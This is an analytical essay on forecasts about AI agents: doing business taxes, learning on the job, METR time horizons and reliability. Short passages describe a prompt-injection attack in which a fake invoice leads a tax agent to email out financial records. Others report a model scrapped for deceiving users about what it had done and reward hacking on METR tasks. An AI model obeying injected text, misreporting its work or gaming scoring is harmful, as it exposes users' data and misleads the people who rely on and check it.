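Graders can also check some long jobs before they are finished. Han and colleagues compared individual boxes on a return with known answers and had the model rewrite only the code for the wrong ones. With GPT-5.5, 95% of returns were then correct, compared with 37.5% with ordinary debugging. The two Claude models did better with ordinary debugging. The technique repairs a program rather than training a model, but it suggests that a tax return can provide feedback long before the IRS responds. There are fewer such checks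 for a job like emailing suppliers for a week.

Patel also worried about training data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of internet text, and there is no comparable body of data on people using computers. He acknowledged that training on text might already teach a model a lot about how software works, or that models might build simple programs to practice on.

The shortage of training data mattered less for basic computer skills than Patel feared. Agents narrowly passed OSWorld's human baseline about six months after his essay, and clicking errors were rare on OSWorld 2.0. Agents can also avoid much of the screen work by writing code, for which there is plenty of training text. Their main weakness now is keeping track of a job as instructions and information change. Records of people doing this over several days are also scarce, so a lack of data may still be limiting agents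 on the hardest part of the job Patel described.

His last reason was that simple ideas take a long time to get working. He counted two years between GPT-4 and o1, the OpenAI model that showed how well reinforcement learning on math and coding problems could work. He expected computer use to be harder. He compared the computer-use agents of 2025 to GPT-2, which came four years before GPT-4, and arrived at 2028 by assuming a similar gap. Until then he expected demonstrations that, like GPT-3, were impressive but not very practical.

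Dots and Muse already look more useful than that for everyday errands. Patel's caution about week-long projects has held up so far, but the length of one earlier wait is weak evidence of how long the next will be. Daniel Kokotajlo reached a similar date by different reasoning. In a comment on the essay, he forecast that AI would surpass the best human programmers in early 2028 and guessed that AI able to do taxes end to end would arrive at roughly the same time. He added that the coding milestone might require longer tasks, in which case AI would be able to do taxes somewhat earlier.

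### Permission and security

Even a capable agent can't do the taxes unless the owner gives it access to email, bank records and shopping accounts. In July 2025, OpenAI limited this access by training its ChatGPT agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, a spokesperson told Sherwood News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised against using the agent for high-stakes work or with a lot of personal information, PC Gamer (2025) reported.

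One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A tax agent is unusually exposed because it has to open messages from strangers, some of which contain invoices, and it also holds financial records and can send email. An attacker could try to make the agent email him those records by hiding instructions in a fake invoice. Blocking any one of these abilities would make the agent safer, but the job requires all of them.

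OpenAI now relies more on permissions and checks. A new Dot can access only its own virtual computer at first, and it asks for each additional tool when it needs it. Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. These measures reduce the chance of a costly mistake, but each request for approval takes some of the owner's time.

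The owner must also be able to trust the agent's account of its work. An agent that falsely reported filing a return could leave its user with an unexpected penalty. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. Grush (2026), in *4 major reasons you won't catch me using Meta's Muse*, likes the idea of an agent that works in the background but doesn't trust the current ones enough to use Muse. Better scores alone won't persuade people like him. An accuracy guarantee such as Magnetic's might help, depending on which losses it covers.

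### The end-2026 forecast

With less than a month left, the forecast as Patel paraphrased it looks wrong. No published test shows an agent reliably doing a business's taxes from the first receipt to the filed return, and results on shorter office tasks suggest that one probably couldn't. Even on an optimistic reading of its November score on OSWorld 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

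The forecast Douglas actually made about taxes is hard to grade because it depended on someone at an AI company working on the problem. Specialist firms clearly have worked on it, but if the large AI companies haven't, his condition was never met and he can't be wrong. That condition makes the forecast of little use to anyone deciding whether to hire an accountant.

His unconditional answers are easier to judge. Agents can plan trips and make purchases, which suggests he was roughly right about flights, though demonstrations don't show how often bookings go wrong. He was probably too confident about expense receipts. Agents can process many of them, but in June they still submitted claims with missing details, and nothing published since shows the reliability that his "Absolutely" implied. If "Absolutely" meant a 95% probability, a miss would give him a Brier score of 0.90. He also expected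 agents to point out what they were unsure about, but in June the weaker ones still guessed or left gaps.

Patel's 2028 date has not yet passed. He gave no month, and Kokotajlo read it as the end of the year. That leaves two years for agents, which now complete perhaps half to three-quarters of two-hour tasks, to become able to handle a week-long task dependably. The tax calculations are no longer a serious obstacle, and agents have improved faster than Patel's comparison with GPT-2 implied. His 50% estimate now looks slightly too low, provided that business owners will give agents the access they need.

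### A junior engineer's day

Douglas separately predicted that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, agents would be able to do nearly a full day of a junior software engineer's work, or work competently on their own for about two hours. This would have been a real advance on the agents of the time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a June 2025 comment on Patel's essay that agents working alone on software failed to match people who had three hours.

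Han and colleagues found that by October 2026, GPT-6 could turn the tax forms and their instructions into a program in one pass, and that the program got 95% of returns right. The finished programs run to more than 10,000 lines, far more than a junior engineer could write and check in a day. However, the job was clearly specified. Other software had already divided the forms into boxes and prepared an empty function for each.

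GPT-5.5, an older model, scored only 17.5% in one pass. This isn't evidence against Douglas's prediction, because the whole tax program is a much larger job than the one he described. He was probably right about well-specified work. He had made an exception for vague tasks, saying that agents struggled when they had to find out what was needed as they went along.

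## The forecast that AI will learn on the job by 2032

People also struggle with vague tasks when they are new to a job, but they improve as they learn what their employer wants, and AI models mostly don't. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this is the main reason companies still need people for office work, and in June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. For his forecast to come true, an AI video editor, to use his example, would have to understand his preferences, channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. AI would also have to learn every other white-collar job as easily and quickly as people do.

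### Why Patel thinks most jobs depend on it

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel starts his argument with his own editors, who became very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and improving their routines. He thinks employees are useful mainly because they absorb context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence.

Models don't improve in this way. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed after the company releases the model. Patel found that a model could still learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after it saw his rewrites. By the next session it had lost what it had learned. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the problem to anterograde amnesia, a condition in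 which people can't form new memories.

A user can write instructions for the next session, but Patel doubts that instructions can replace practice. He imagines a saxophone student who makes one attempt and leaves, and a teacher who writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play. No student will play well on a first try, however good the notes become.

Patel concludes that AI won't be able to do most white-collar work until it can learn on the job. He had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at simple tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, so he still hired people. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken expected companies to automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stopped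 then.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt replied that something else was holding AI back on most useful tasks, usually that the models were bad agents or got confused. The failures on OSWorld 2.0 fit his view, because agents lost track of instructions within a single job, and learning from one job to the next could not have helped much with that. Such learning will matter more as agents stop making those mistakes.

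### How an AI could learn a job

The simplest method is never to end the session. A model's context window is the amount of text and images it can take in at once, and a large enough window could hold a record of everything that has happened on the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that a million tokens of text would take a person days or weeks to read. A computer-use agent fills a window that size much faster, because it holds only about 550 to 1,000 screenshots.

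One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, who had worked on long contexts for almost three years, favored this method but listed three obstacles. A software engineer's career might amount to a trillion tokens, a million times more than a large context window could hold. Each new token takes more compute to generate as the context grows. The first few examples help a lot, but the benefit of adding more soon tapers off.

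Keeping a long context takes a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel says that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context, so a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes. Its weights hold about 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on, roughly 35 million times less. Researchers have found ways to compress the context, but an agent that keeps a full record will always need more memory as the job goes on.

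A much cheaper method is for the agent to write notes on what it has learned and read them at the start of the next session. One line can explain what a client's "miscellaneous" payments mean, and the owner can correct it if it's wrong. Notes work less well for judgments that are hard to put into words, and they can leave out something important. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement they had made together because its summary didn't include the reason for it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests writing the reason into the code itself, next to the change. He suspects that about ten such tricks, used together, would deal with most of Patel's complaints.

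With retrieval, the agent keeps a large archive outside its context window and searches it for what the task requires. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that good retrieval and stronger models will produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. He cites an estimate that everything he had published there came to 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some models' context windows. In his view, models do badly at jobs like Patel's because nobody has given them a full record of the work.

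Often no such record exists. Another of Patel's readers described a designer who had left the company after more than 1,000 hours of conversations with colleagues, most of which nobody had written down. The reader expected the replacement to need 6 to 12 months to become as productive. An agent that joined every meeting could record more of these conversations, but it would still have missed those from the years before it arrived.

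A company could also train a copy of the model on one user's corrections. Greenblatt thought that fairly simple training would solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use. He also thought that models in general are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, and that they learn less from each example. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, does learn from its users, but it receives more than 400 million requests a day and uses them all to learn which edits people accept. One podcast host's corrections would provide only a tiny fraction of that data.

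The most ambitious approach is to update the weights as a routine part of the work. Patel describes a technique called on-policy self-distillation, which could work like this:

1. The model works with a user for a week and builds up a long context.
2. A copy without that context tries to solve the same problems.
3. Training adjusts the copy's weights until its predictions match those of the experienced version.

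The copy should then retain the useful lessons without needing the full record. This method doesn't require a separate grader, and it gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning may give a single reward at the end. But the copy can only learn what the experienced version had learned, including its mistakes.

Patel also discusses a more speculative idea he calls dreaming, in which the agent builds a simulation of its workplace and practices there. EfficientZero, an AI that plays Atari games, would probably beat a human novice after each had two hours of practice on a new game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. Simulating a firm's clients and staff accurately would be far harder than simulating an Atari game.

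Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. If one model learns from all its users, a malicious user might also be able to teach it something harmful.

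Cost could restrict such learning to large firms at first. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel explains that computers run a model efficiently only when thousands of requests share the same weights. Serving one person from a private set of weights might take more than 100 times as much computing power per request. Small add-ons to a shared model would avoid most of this extra computing, if they can hold enough of what the agent has learned. Otherwise, the small firms in the bookkeeping example would probably have to rely on notes and retrieval for some time.

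### Whether broad training and long context are enough

Amodei thinks AI could do most of this work without learning as an employee does. When Patel interviewed him in February 2026, he argued that a model trained on enough different tasks starts with much broader knowledge than any new employee, and can pick up the rest from its context. He wasn't sure this would be enough for everything, but he expected it to be enough for AI companies to earn trillions of dollars. His version of the AI video editor would watch Patel's old interviews, read what the audience wrote about them, study the history of edits and question the staff before doing the job.

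Amodei's best evidence came from software. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and users of Claude Code rarely complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code already contains most of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei thought this supported his view, because a model that can learn from reading what a person would need six months to learn has learned that part of the job in context.

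So the disagreement is largely about how much of the work in other jobs is recorded. Accounting is fairly close to software in this respect, since a firm has years of ledgers, invoices and tax returns. A video editor's taste is harder to find in files, though some of it shows in past edits. Broad training and long context will therefore probably be enough for some occupations well before others, so Patel's claim about white-collar work as a whole looks too general.

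Employers also put far more effort into training people than into teaching an AI the job, as Mowshowitz points out. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he suggests giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same attention a new video editor would get over six months. He bets that with copious notes it could then do most of the job's tasks, though a person would still have to supervise it. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Even if he is right, an agent that needs continual supervision doesn't meet Patel's standard.

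### Teaching skills one at a time

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found further evidence in how AI companies spend their money. They pay other firms to create environments where AI practices using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

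Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained to do it. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way. A human assistant learns the task from a few explanations, and Patel doubts that it would ever be worthwhile to build separate training for every small task of this kind.

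The example is convincing, but the argument about spending is weaker. Even a company that expected on-the-job learning to arrive in 2029 would profit from a model that could use Excel in 2026. Teaching that skill once would also be cheaper than having every customer's agent learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but says that people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. The spending therefore suggests that AI companies don't expect human-like learning within the next year or two, but it is weak evidence about 2029 or 2032.

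Varied training might also teach models how to learn. In the Dwarkesh Podcast comments, a reader suggested that a model trained in enough different environments may become better at working out the next one. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster, with no further training. AI companies could run this test, but outsiders usually don't know which environments a model trained in.

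According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), models trained to reason got much better at math, logic and coding but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organize an event. One senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had made him expect human-level AI later. Agents have since become much better at such errands, but companies have also trained them directly on this kind of work, so the improvement doesn't prove that their skills in math, logic and coding carried over.

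Direct training has limits too. Patel pointed out in June 2026 that a model needs to attempt a task thousands of times from the same starting point to learn it this way. Developers can arrange this for office software by building imitation websites, as XLANG Lab did for OSWorld 2.0, but they can't replay a court case or the first five years of a business. For such work, AI would have to learn from a few real attempts, as people do.

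### Measuring improvement from experience

Most benchmarks can't test on-the-job learning because the testers wipe the model's memory after each task. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) explains that a model can score well on them without learning anything from experience. Asawa and other researchers built a test that can tell whether a model scores well because it learned from experience. The test appears online as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

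The test has 301 tasks in six sequences. In one sequence, the agent fixes 19 problems in the same codebase and scores higher for using fewer steps, so remembering where things are helps. In another, it plays 120 hands of poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses. In a third, it answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose structure changes along the way, so some of what it has learned goes out of date. The other three involve radio signals, patient survival and furniture sales.

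Each system does the tasks once with its memory intact and once with a reset after every task. The researchers then calculate

gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

They rescale the results so that a gain of 0 means no improvement and 1 means reaching a reference ceiling. The overall reward uses a similar scale, but with the same memoryless baseline for every system. The table shows the average results for two models with different kinds of memory:

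| Model and memory | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, earlier tasks kept in context | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 0.132 | 0.182 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, earlier tasks kept in context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (retrieves stored memories) | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (maintains a written playbook) | 0.066 | 0.077 | $63 |

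The models did learn, but the largest gain covered only about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling. Results also varied a lot between sequences. In one, GPT-5.4 earned 46.2 points when it kept earlier tasks in context and 19.8 without memory. It also earned 19.8 with ACE, so the playbook did not help there. *Continual Learning Bench* reports that agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they already knew.

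These results give Patel some support, since both models in the table scored lower with notes than with the full record. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad, but it scored poorly either way. The test also favors long context, because a sequence of at most 120 tasks is much shorter than six months in a job. An agent that had to discard most of its record might depend on notes even if they worked poorly.

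General ability did not reliably predict learning. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 0.195, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. But *ContinualSkillBench*, a test from August 2026, found that stronger models benefited more reliably than weaker ones from keeping and revising written skills. If that pattern holds, notes will become more useful as models improve, which weakens the saxophone analogy, because a better model is like a more talented student reading the same notes.

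Neither test can show when AI will reach human-level learning. The models on the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard date from spring 2026 and are several generations behind today's best. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so nobody knows how far a gain of 0.24 falls short of what a new employee would achieve.

### From 2026 to 2035

Several people have predicted when AI will learn on the job, but they had different standards in mind:

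| Forecaster | What AI would do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Lambert, 2025 | Learn from context in a way that feels like rapid adaptation | About 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Learn on the job as Patel describes | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Match a video editor with six months' experience | About 50% within one to three years |
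| Patel, June 2025 | Learn any white-collar job as a human does | 50% by 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Reach human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports Douglas's prediction, which has only a few weeks left to come true. In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something yet to come, and agents that keep notes fall far short of what he means by it. But "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas could claim success if he likes the current memory features. Amodei was more careful. Besides giving even odds on one to three years, he put the chance of such AI within ten years at 95% or more.

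Kokotajlo made his forecast in the same comment on Patel's essay as his guess about taxes. He agreed with Patel about most things and disagreed mainly about how fast research would move. He thought AI would speed up the search for better algorithms once it surpassed the best human programmers, which he then expected in early 2028. AI would next take over AI research entirely, and an innovation that might otherwise have arrived in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. He expected crude versions of learning on the job first, with developers retraining a model every week, and eventually every day, on data that included its work in real jobs.

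Patel rejected this argument in his December essay because he finds it very implausible that AI without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated researchers for most of a century. His objection is less decisive than it sounds, because much research on learning algorithms consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which suits current models well. Greenblatt, who roughly agreed with Patel's dates in June 2025, also thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best humans.

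Timing is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That is a large move toward Kokotajlo's view, but to reach a 50% chance of human-like learning, someone who accepts 30% would also have to think that human researchers, partly helped by AI, had a good chance of solving the problem first.

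Patel has not published a new median date. His December range of 5 to 10 years runs from late 2030 to late 2035, which includes 2032. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and to make significant progress on it by 2030 without automating all knowledge work.

His later essays are more optimistic about the technology. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to build continuous learning into current models. A year later he thought several methods ought to work, and he described how they might be used by the end of 2027. An agent would work beside someone for a week, the person would approve the result, and the model would absorb the lessons into its weights. He wrote that by then most improvement in AI would come from experience after release.

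This makes 2032 look late for a first useful version of on-the-job learning, which now seems more likely than not to arrive before 2030. The date is more reasonable for Patel's stricter milestone. An agent that needed twice as many corrections as a human bookkeeper would fail his test, even if many firms were willing to use it.

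## Extrapolating from task length, and the problem of reliability

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both base their dates for automated AI research partly on one trend, the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this trend with a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an AI can complete it at a stated success rate. The horizon has grown faster than Greenblatt and many others expected. But the best-known figure is for a 50% success rate, and an employer who wants to stop checking the work needs a much higher one.

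### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all scored by a program. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

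Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. It estimated the times for 21 tasks itself. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

The variable t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability. Its input is zero when t equals h, which gives a probability of 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, and in 2025 it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and the gap is fivefold, the curve predicts 80% success on two-hour tasks and 20% on 50-hour tasks.

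The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

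### How fast the horizon is growing

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days. If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours, or a month of working time, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

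Estimates based on newer models are faster:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 207 days |
| Since 2023, enlarged set of January 2026 | 131 days |
| Since 2024, enlarged set of January 2026 | 89 days |
| Frontier models, November 2026 update | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

Some of the difference comes from the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

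By spring the enlarged set also had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 of its tasks took eight hours or more, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. METR added much longer tasks for the November update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. However, most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

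The speed of growth is better established than any one model's horizon. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on the choice of curve. METR reported in March 2026 that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

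A horizon estimate can also rest on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of the best models rose from one hour to four in 2025, and that the original set had just 14 tasks in that range. Some doublings are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

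Some successes aren't real, because an agent can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Researchers call this reward hacking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

Even people who follow these measurements closely have struggled to predict them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead, which is over two and a half 40-hour work weeks.

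### Greenblatt's extrapolation

In August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that if this trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by around August 2029. He was not very confident in extending the trend that far.

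The starting point follows from his other numbers. Four years is 1,461 days, which allows 8.6 doublings of 170 days each. These multiply the horizon by about 386, and

167 hours ÷ 386 ≈ 0.43 hours ≈ 26 minutes

This is close to GPT-5's measured 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Greenblatt was therefore extending the measured trend, without assuming any breakthrough.

The next table compares his trend with METR's later estimates. Its 50% figures start from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes.

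| Date | Success rate | Greenblatt's trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 80% | 1 hour | 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| March 2026 | 50% | 5 hours | 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours) |
| November 2026 | 50% | 15 hours | About a work week |

Progress has been faster than the trend, although the lower ends of METR's ranges in March were still compatible with it, and the November estimate comes from different tasks. Greenblatt had expected a 50% horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028, which implies a one-week horizon in mid-2027. Agents reached a one-week horizon at least seven months before that.

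Greenblatt's date for month-long tasks now looks too late. In March the 80% horizon was an eighth of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a five-hour horizon at 80%. The 80% horizon must double five more times to reach 167 hours, or a month of work, which would take until about mid-2028 at the current speed and until early 2029 at Greenblatt's. He gave a 25% chance of this by the start of 2028, which would have required a doubling every 96 days, slightly faster than the current rate of one about every 110 days.

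Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely the doublings in task length were to speed up. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that they would come twice as fast as Greenblatt expected before AI reached month-long tasks, and Greenblatt gave 10–15%. So far the doublings have come about one and a half times as fast as Greenblatt expected, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

A month-long horizon would still not mean that AI could do a month of anyone's job. Greenblatt guessed that going from 80% success on month-long benchmark tasks to fully automating research engineering would take about two more years. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. It is also unclear which tasks a month-long test should include, and different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends.

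### Why high reliability takes longer

Suppose that a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance of finishing the job correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Cutting an agent's error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from about 37% to about 90%, if errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail.

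*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies the same reasoning to METR's horizons. Ord assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, much as a radioactive substance decays:

p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, an agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks, a quarter of 20-hour tasks and an eighth of 30-hour tasks. The next table shows the longest tasks it can complete at higher success rates, according to that model and to a METR curve with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

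| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

The measurements are too rough to show which is right. In March 2026 the 50% horizon was eight times the 80% horizon, a much wider gap than Ord's model predicts. But if METR's largest adjustments for the choice of curve applied in full, the 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to about eight and the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to three. The gap would then be slightly narrower than the model predicts.

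If the doublings continue, agents will reach high reliability on tasks of a given length some time after they reach 50%. In Ord's model the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and it takes 6.1 doublings to grow by that factor. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would become 99% reliable on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they first managed half of them. On METR's curve the delay would be about 28 months. To do a full eight-hour day's work with 99% reliability, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours in Ord's model, which is more than three months of human work. The best agents, now at about 40 hours, would reach that in roughly 14 months if that pace held, though only on the kind of tasks METR uses.

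Long horizons matter less for repetitive work, but reliability matters just as much. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. By the same logic, a bookkeeper who enters 400 invoices has done one short task 400 times. Each invoice could be well within an agent's horizon, but an agent that handles each one correctly 99.9% of the time would have only a 67% chance of entering all 400 without a mistake.

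### When agents check their own work

Ord's model treats a mistake as permanent, but an agent that notices a mistake can often fix it. If the agent in the 100-step job repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing correctly rises from 37% to 90%. The failure rate may also stop being constant, because a late check can lead the agent to fix an error made hours earlier. METR's measurements already include the effect of any repairs the agent makes during a run.

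Checking works well when the agent can compare its work with something external. It can run tests on code, and the models that wrote tax programs did much better when they could run and debug them. It can also check its ledger against the bank statement. But it has no similar way to check whether a client will accept the tone of an email, and it can't take the email back after sending it.

Models that check their work without outside evidence can introduce new errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reviews experiments in which models asked to reconsider their answers changed some correct ones to wrong ones. If the agent above fixed nine out of ten errors but also got one in every 100 correct steps wrong when checking, its effective error rate would be 1.09% per step. It would finish correctly 33% of the time, slightly less often than if it had never checked.

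Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rates of models that answered without reasoning first. A version of Qwen3 that did reason first was about as accurate after 100 turns as at the start. Nearly all newer agents reason before acting, so this problem may affect them less, but the agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 still rarely corrected their mistakes.

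Differences between tasks also make the model inaccurate. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the two-hour tasks and always failed on another third, so much of its failure rate came from tasks it couldn't do at all. This is better for an employer than random failure, because a firm that knew which third the agent always got right could hand over those tasks and stop checking them.

### Measuring reliability directly

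METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

An 80% horizon has a subtler limitation. An agent can reach 80% by always succeeding on four tasks out of five, or by succeeding four times out of five on every task. Researchers at Princeton University tried to separate these cases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured four things:

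- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with small changes in the instructions or the software
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its success
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause

One study tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen much more. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are a weak guide to how today's agents perform. But the result shows that reliability doesn't automatically improve as fast as accuracy. There was a similar gap on the bookkeeping tasks of APEX-Accounting. The best model solved far more of them at least once than any model solved on every attempt.

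OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks that involved inference (running finished models). The 46% average is therefore of little use to a manager deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular task.

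These results also suggest a 50% horizon of only a few hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. The investor and author Ramez Naam found a larger difference at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

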